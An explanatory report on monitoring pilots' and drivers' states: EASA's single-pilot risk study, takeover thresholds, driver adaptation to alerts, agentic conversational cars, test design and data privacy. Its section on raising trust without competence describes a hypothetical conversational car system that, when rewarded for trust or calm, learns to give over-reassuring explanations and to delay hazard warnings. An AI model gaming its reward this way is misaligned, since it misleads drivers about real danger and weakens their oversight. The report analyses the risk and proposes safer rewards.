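Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot could sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. This would reduce the number of pilots on long flights. Single-pilot operations would have only one person in the cockpit from departure to arrival. EU rules currently require two pilots on any jet used for commercial air transport.

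The manufacturers argue that automation can already manage long stretches of cruise, and that new aircraft systems, procedures and training could compensate for the missing pilot. Puca and Guglieri (2024), in *Enabling Civil Single-Pilot Operations*, cite an estimate by the bank UBS that single-pilot flying would save the world's airlines $15 billion in operating costs. They also mention a projected pilot shortage and name Embraer as one manufacturer interested in single-pilot airliners.

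The Air Force's approach of waiting fails in this setting. An airliner can cruise on autopilot for hours without any input, so its flight path is the same whether the pilot is watching the instruments or has died. The aircraft behaves differently only once something requires a response from the pilot, and by then it may be too late for anyone else to help.

Today, the other pilot does the monitoring, mostly through ordinary conversation and cross-checks. A machine could prompt a lone pilot to press a button every ten minutes, which would limit how long a collapse could go unnoticed. But the prompts would interrupt a healthy pilot a dozen times or more in two hours, and they would fail to detect a pilot who was confused by a stroke but could still press the button. An empty seat is also ambiguous, since a lone pilot may have gone to the toilet.

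### What EASA's study found

EASA commissioned research on both proposals from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) compares normal two-pilot flights with flights on which one pilot rests. It draws on interviews with industry, a large survey, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

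EASA concluded that, with the current cockpit, a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Its main concerns are the monitoring of pilot incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs such as toilet breaks. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, determines how useful the resting pilot would be in an emergency.

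| | Controlled rest today | Proposed solo stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 45 minutes | 120 to 150 minutes |
| Recovery after waking | 20 minutes before the pilot may take control | Earlier research suggests allowing for up to 35 minutes |

An airliner cruising at 900 km/h covers 525 kilometres in 35 minutes. The crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes to respond. A single pilot in the same position would have had nobody to consult while a colleague woke up.

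The simulator evidence on sleep inertia was less alarming than the earlier research. Rutten and colleagues report no measurable effect on crew performance when a failure cut the rest period short, but the experiment had few participants and could easily have missed an effect. Crews also said that working together again was hard, partly because the resting pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long.

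In the failure experiments, most participants had difficulty keeping to the recovery period after waking. Several called a fixed waiting time artificial and thought it unrealistic to expect a captain who had just woken up to stay out of an emergency. A rule that keeps a groggy pilot away from the controls therefore offers limited protection when the other pilot most needs help. An alertness monitor might set the waiting time better than a fixed number of minutes, but pilots would still be reluctant to wait.

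The study found that the safety case for using one pilot is unproven, not that one pilot could never be safe enough. Part of the reason is that manufacturers did not give Rutten and colleagues details of their planned systems for briefing a pilot who returns to duty, so the researchers could not estimate how well these would work.

Pilots' organisations draw a firmer conclusion. The European Cockpit Association believes the idea has stalled, at least for now, Flyer reports. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, says that smaller crews would bring new risks "that cannot be effectively mitigated under current conditions", as quoted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The US Air Line Pilots Association also opposes the change, while Airbus is likely to continue its research, according to AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot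 Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025). Both sides have a financial interest, the unions in protecting jobs and the manufacturers in selling aircraft, so neither position settles the matter, but EASA's finding puts the burden of proof on the manufacturers.

EASA has not permanently ruled out the idea. It says a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors alertness and incapacitation, and protects against security threats might eventually allow new ways of operating, but the equipment would first have to prove its benefit on normal two-pilot flights. Starting there makes sense because the second pilot can confirm whether an alarm was right and step in if the monitor misses something.

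### A wrong takeover or a missed one

All of these systems have to balance taking control from someone who is still capable against leaving control with someone who is not.

| System | If it takes over wrongly | If it fails to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | A sudden climb spoils the manoeuvre and could endanger aircraft flying close by | The aircraft hits the ground within seconds |
| Autoland | The flight diverts, and controllers clear other traffic out of its way | The aircraft flies on until it crashes |
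| Emergency stop | A car with a healthy driver stops in traffic | A car continues with nobody in control |
| Incapacity monitor in a one-pilot airliner | The machine displaces the only pilot who is awake | Nobody responds to the next failure |

Missing a real emergency is nearly always worse than taking over unnecessarily, but incapacity is so rare that taking over on weak evidence would produce far too many mistakes. Suppose that missing an incapacitated airline pilot does 1,000 times as much harm as displacing a healthy one. Minimizing expected harm would then justify a takeover once the probability of incapacity passed 0.1%. At that threshold, about 999 takeovers in 1,000 would displace a pilot who was fit to fly. With so many mistakes, it would no longer be safe to assume that each does little harm, because some would occur while the pilot was dealing with a problem that the machine had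 misunderstood, as happened with MCAS.

An airliner could reduce this drawback by taking smaller steps first. It could prompt the pilot, then wake the resting colleague, and start an automatic diversion only if neither responded. There is usually time for these steps in level cruise, but there would not be if an engine failed on take-off, which is one reason why single-pilot operations are a harder case than letting one of two pilots rest.

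Whether the person can cancel the takeover matters as much as the threshold. The King Air pilots could have switched Autoland off, and F-16 pilots can override a recovery, so pilots can reverse a wrong activation. But a pilot who intended harm could use the same override. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. A system that he could not cancel might have prevented this, but it would also prevent a healthy pilot from reversing a wrong activation.

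## How people adapt to these systems, and how the systems are tested and approved

After six months with an assistance system, a driver has learned when it warns, what it misses and how to silence it. This learning changes how much the system helps, whether it is conventional or state-aware. In a state-aware system, it also changes what the measurements of the driver mean, because a glance at the road or a drop in workload may be a response to the system itself.

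### Learning when the alert will come

The clearest evidence that drivers learn the timing of reminders is a month-long IIHS study in which Tesla drivers came to respond to them faster but did not hold the wheel more consistently. Drivers could also learn the timing of camera-based warnings. If the car warns them after five seconds of looking away, they can look up after four. Drivers new to the system probably glance at the road to check traffic, but experienced users may do so only to reset the timer. An attention estimator trained on new users would then overestimate how attentive experienced users are.

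Alerts can also make people more careful. In the driving simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), repeated takeover requests led drivers to pay less attention to a tablet while the car drove itself. This may be because a takeover request requires real work from drivers, who can silence a reminder just by touching the wheel. The requests also raised the drivers' workload. A system that measured workload just after a request would partly measure the effect of its own alert, and could wrongly classify the traffic as more demanding than before.

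### Leaving the watching to the monitor

Drivers may also look away more because they expect the car to warn them. Suppose a driver without a monitor takes ten dangerously long looks away per 100 hours, and a monitor would interrupt nine of them. If the driver then looks away three times as often, the monitor interrupts 27 of the 30 looks and misses three, so the driver is still much safer than before. But if sunglasses block the camera, the monitor interrupts none of the 30, and the driver is worse off than someone who never had a monitor. The car therefore has to make it obvious when the monitor is not working.

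Little direct evidence exists on the strength of this effect. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibration cues for drivers, cites a 2018 study by Banks and colleagues in which drivers of Level 2 cars became complacent and trusted the automation too much. That finding concerns trust in the automation as a whole, and drivers might have more or less trust in a camera's ability to notice their inattention. To measure the effect, researchers could let people use a monitor for several weeks, disable it without their knowledge during a simulator drive, and compare their glances with those of people who had never had one.

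### Losing track of an adaptive system

Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow (2005), in *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context*, warn that help triggered by brain signals can recreate familiar problems of automation. They worked at Honeywell on a wearable system for foot soldiers that estimated mental state from EEG, heart activity, pupil size and skin conductance. When workload was high, the system could hold back less important messages, guide the soldier along a safer route with vibrations from a belt, or prepare a request for medical evacuation. When a soldier's attention declined while watching camera images for long periods, it could draw yellow boxes around likely targets.

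Each kind of help takes over a different part of the task, so a soldier has to know which kinds are active. A soldier who doesn't know the system is holding back messages might think none have arrived. Pilots can also lose track of an autopilot's mode, but they usually select it themselves. The soldier's system switches help on in response to a change in the soldier's body, which the soldier may not have noticed.

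Mathan and colleagues therefore showed an icon whenever the system was deferring messages. The belt's pulses made the navigation help hard to miss, and the system sent an evacuation request only after the soldier had approved it. The software combined several measures to keep the help from switching on and off with every fluctuation in the signals. A later version also used the most frequent classification within a time window, which delays the help much as a hold time does.

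Participants' training was meant to prevent complacency. They learned that the target detector was only about 68% accurate and that they should keep looking for targets themselves. With its help, they detected over 80% of the targets, so they were probably not just accepting its suggestions. But the experiment was short and participants had just been warned about the detector's errors, so it does not show how carefully they would check after months of mostly good advice.

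### When each side keeps reacting to the other

Help that works reduces workload, so the workload reading no longer shows how difficult the task is. Suppose a system starts to help when workload exceeds 7. A task produces a workload of 9, and the help removes 4. The reading drops to 5, the system stops helping, and the person suddenly faces a workload of 9 again. Lowering the stopping threshold to 6 would not solve this, because 5 is still below it. The system should stop only when:

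measured workload + workload removed by the help < starting threshold

In the example, 5 + 4 = 9, so the help continues until the task itself becomes easier. This rule requires an estimate of how much the help removes, which probably varies between people. Mathan and colleagues avoided needing this estimate by ending the help based on the state of the task. Message scheduling stopped when the soldier had caught up on the deferred messages, and navigation cues stopped at the destination.

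Thirteen experienced video game players tested the system in a simulated battle. With its help, they answered twice as many messages, did almost twice as well on questions about the situation and ran into a third as many ambushes. In a separate comparison between groups, those with help detected 30% more targets. Mathan and colleagues compared the complete system with no help at all, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment cannot show which design choices mattered. It also cannot show that the brain signals contributed to the improvement.

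The person and the machine can also react to each other very quickly. This may explain the rapid switching in Prinzel's experiment, since each switch could change the person's engagement and so trigger the next one.

A slower version could develop in a car that adapts to its driver. Suppose the car warns when a look away from the road lasts 20% longer than the driver's usual longest look, which is 2 seconds at first. The driver gets used to looking away until just before the warning, at 2.4 seconds. The car updates its baseline to match and moves the warning to 2.9 seconds, and the driver adjusts again. After five rounds, the driver's longest look lasts about 5 seconds, although each change was small. A fixed upper limit would stop the drift but would make the system slightly less personal.

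### A driver who says "I'm ready"

Cars that can hold a conversation can influence the behaviour they measure in more ways. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) examines this for Level 3 cars with "agentic" software, which pursues a goal by reasoning, acting and adjusting to the response. In the paper's example, the driver is watching a film when the car comes to unfamiliar roadworks. The car tells the driver to stop the film and check the road. The driver says "I'm ready" after a quick look up.

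A driver who looks at roadworks when the car asks may have understood them or may only be complying. What the driver says could express readiness to drive, confidence in the car or a wish to cooperate. Feng separates looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to take over and being able to control the car, because these develop at different speeds. A driver can look at the road within a second of being asked and still be unable to control the car.

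Feng therefore distinguishes revealed behaviour from induced behaviour. A spontaneous look at the blocked lane reveals something about the driver's attention. A look that follows a request is at least partly a product of the request. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Assume that there is a 50% chance that the driver is ready before the glance, and that the other probabilities are as follows:

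| Glance | Chance of it if the driver is ready | Chance of it if not ready | Resulting chance that the driver is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% |
| After a request | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |

The camera records the same eye movement whether a person looks up spontaneously or after a request. But almost everyone looks up after a request, so that glance barely changes the estimate of whether the person is ready to take control. A system that used the figures for spontaneous glances would greatly overestimate the person's readiness when handing over control.

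Feng thinks existing driver models can still be useful. Sometimes it is enough to adjust their thresholds or refit them to data from the new kind of interaction. The model needs a record of what the car has said only if that record explains differences in drivers' responses that the other measurements don't.

The car could also ask a more revealing question, such as which lane is open. A driver who has not understood the scene will find this harder to answer than "Are you ready?", although with two lanes a guess would be right half the time. The question also takes time and attention. At 30 metres per second, roadworks 600 metres ahead are 20 seconds away. A 6-second exchange would leave 14 seconds, too few for a driver who needs 15. If the car were already travelling at 20 metres per second, the roadworks would be 30 seconds away, leaving 24 after the exchange.

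Feng therefore proposes planning dialogue and driving together. Before the car asks anything, the software would work out what the answer could contribute, how long it can wait, and what the car will do if the answer is unclear or never comes. The driving has to stay safe throughout the exchange. The wording matters because "you can continue reading" implies that the car will keep control. This approach resembles the earlier POMDP example of warning and then watching for a reaction, but with many more possible messages and answers.

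*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* synthesizes earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it does not establish that joint planning produces better takeovers. Feng suggests comparing joint planning with separately designed dialogue and driving software that has the same sensors and time available. The comparison should count unnecessary interruptions, missed chances to prepare the driver, and failures after the system had confidently judged the driver ready. Existing evidence covers only part of this. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the study did not establish whether they took over any better.

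### Raising trust without raising competence

Developers could also train a conversational system to increase drivers' trust or keep them calm, since both are easier to measure than safety. Suppose a car can handle seven in ten roadworks, but after a failure the driver thinks it can handle only five. A good explanation might raise the driver's estimate to seven, while a more reassuring one might raise it to nine. A system rewarded for trust would learn to give the more reassuring explanation, even though the car drives no better and the driver now sees less reason to watch it.

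Keeping people calm is a poor goal for similar reasons. A system rewarded for a low heart rate could learn to delay alarming messages, including warnings about real hazards. A driver frightened because the car is drifting towards a barrier needs the car to stop drifting, and soothing words would make the fear less useful as a prompt to act.

Feng points out that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore people's acceptance of the car before its driving has improved. Feng also suggests investigating whether good route advice leads people to trust the steering. Researchers could test this by varying the quality of the advice and the driving independently, then observing when people monitor the car or take over. Satisfaction scores would not be enough, because in a study Feng cites, passengers rated a talking car favourably while trying to get round its refusal to speed.

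A safer reward would penalise the gap between the driver's expectations and the car's actual performance at each task. The developer would then have to measure that performance, and do so again after every software update. An update that makes the car better at motorway driving but worse at handling roadworks would leave an experienced driver with outdated expectations, and could also make the car's stored profile of that driver out of date.

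### Testing across people, states and months

Conventional automatic braking can work the same way for every driver, so engineers mainly have to vary the traffic, road and weather in tests. For a state-aware version, they also have to vary the driver. If there are 50 traffic situations and the system responds differently to attentive, distracted, drowsy and unresponsive drivers, there are 200 combinations. Including ten groups of people at three stages of experience (the first day, after a month and after six months) raises the total to 6,000. Engineers can test a sample of these, but they have to show that serious problems are unlikely in the untested combinations.

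Recordings can replace only part of this work. They can show whether an estimator would have recognised a drowsy driver, but not how that driver would have responded to a new warning, because the driver never heard it. Feng recommends testing predictions on styles of interaction absent from the training data, as well as on new people. Developers should also record the occasions when the system could have given a prompt but did not. Otherwise, prompts may seem helpful only because the system gave them in easier situations or to more responsive drivers.

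Serious failures are rare, so experiments need large samples to study them. Suppose that 2% of takeovers go badly with fixed timing and 1% with timing based on the driver's state. By the standard formula, an experiment would need about 2,300 takeovers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if each person contributed several. Most experiments on state-aware assistance have had a few dozen participants or fewer. Experiments this small can detect large changes in steering or workload, but usually not a halving of rare failures.

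The choice of comparison group determines what a trial can prove:

| State-triggered help compared with | What an advantage would show |
|---|---|
| No help | The complete system is useful. |
| The same help all the time | Holding help back at other times is useful. |
| The same amount of help at random times or on another person's schedule | The timing is useful. |
| The same help with a trigger based only on traffic, vehicle and task | Estimating the person's state adds something that conventional automation cannot provide. |

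The last comparison is the most relevant to the choice between state-aware and conventional designs, but few experiments include it. The robot-arm study by Liang and colleagues did, but with very small groups. Prinzel tested only the timing, and Mathan and colleagues tested only the complete system. A system that stores information about its users also needs to be compared with versions that store only recent events or nothing, as Feng suggests.

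Researchers also have to choose the baseline carefully. *When Context Dominates* (2026) challenges the assumption that a driver with no other task is calm and ready to take over. Questionnaires, skin conductance and fNIRS all suggested that passively monitoring the car itself demands attention. An estimator trained on data that labels these drivers "low workload" would learn the wrong baseline.

### Choosing pilots for the tests

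The 737 MAX accidents led Congress to demand realistic assumptions about response times, and led GAMA to advise manufacturers on selecting test pilots. GAMA recommends three to five crews for certification tests, including pilots from the certification authority. The sample should include pilots near the minimum experience for the aircraft and others with more than 3,000 flight hours. Where practical, the pilots should come from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds.

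Airline and other operational pilots should be the first choice as test subjects for certification, and the manufacturer's development test pilots should be the last. Nobody who helped design the system or write the test scenarios should be a test subject. Participants need enough training to use the equipment, but the training should not draw so much attention to one failure that they expect it. This addresses the weakness that the MAX review panel found in earlier response-time figures. The advice is not mandatory, and manufacturers may weigh representativeness against cost and availability.

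A test with five crews has about a 97% chance of revealing a design problem that affects half of all crews. For a problem that affects one crew in ten, the chance is only 41%, and with three crews it is 27%. GAMA's list of ways pilots should differ covers experience, background and body size, but not tiredness or workload. GAMA mentions fatigue mainly as a possible side effect of repeated test scenarios. A state-aware cockpit would need tests with the same pilots both rested and tired, because an estimator that works for five rested crews may fail when one of them has been awake all night.

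### EASA's guidance on human-AI teaming

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) is the most detailed official guidance on cockpit software of this kind. Its levels are unrelated to the driving levels for cars. Level 1 software assists a person with information or decisions, while Level 2 software decides or acts under human oversight. Level 2 includes cooperation, in which the division of work follows a set pattern, and collaboration, in which the person and the software can revise that division as they go. EASA's example of collaboration is a virtual co-pilot for single-pilot flights.

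To collaborate with the pilot, the software should maintain a picture of the aircraft, its surroundings and the pilot's state. EASA calls this a "situation representation" to avoid implying that software is aware. The software should also detect poor decisions under time pressure and propose a better option early enough for the pilot to use it. The pilot can reject the proposal. EASA mentions stress in the pilot's voice as a possible clue to a poor decision, but sets no required accuracy for detecting it. A pilot may sound stressed while making a good decision, so the software would also have to assess the decision.

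Other objectives would help pilots keep track of what the software is doing. It should announce actions that affect the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, before it takes them. Its explanations should be short when time is limited and more detailed otherwise. Either the pilot or the software may change how they divide the work, but the other needs to be notified.

EASA's proposed rules for AI in aviation are not yet binding. In its conference paper *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) lists a first set from November 2025 and says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

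The 2024 guidance covers only machine learning, so it leaves out assistants that work purely from hand-written rules. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft successor that adds such systems, along with advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. For cars and aircraft, the EU's AI Act relies mainly on each sector's own legislation to introduce its requirements (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, 2026), so it does not directly fill the gap in the 2024 guidance.

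### Who may keep the data

An insurer could use a record of eyelid closures to contest a claim, or an employer could use it to discipline a pilot, and a pulse sensor may reveal a heart condition. People who fear these outcomes have a reason to cover the camera or switch the system off.

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 made drowsiness and distraction warnings compulsory, but the systems may not continuously record or retain data beyond what they need for their purpose. They must delete the data immediately after processing and may not give third parties access to it. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, adds stricter conditions for health data. An employer can rarely rely on a pilot's consent, because the pilot may not feel free to refuse.

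The AI Act also bans software that infers emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. According to its preamble, detecting fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents does not count as inferring emotions. A system that estimated a pilot's frustration would probably need the safety exception. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives a car's owner or lessee the rights to data in its crash recorder, but does not clearly cover camera data stored elsewhere.

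Deleting gaze data immediately protects drivers but makes the systems harder to evaluate. After the San Antonio crash, the NTSB could show that BlueCruise had missed repeated glances because the car had stored five seconds of gaze data. Immediate deletion would have removed that evidence, and it would also prevent researchers from studying how drivers' glances change over months. Manufacturers could record volunteers for months, but people willing to be filmed for that long may not drive like everyone else.
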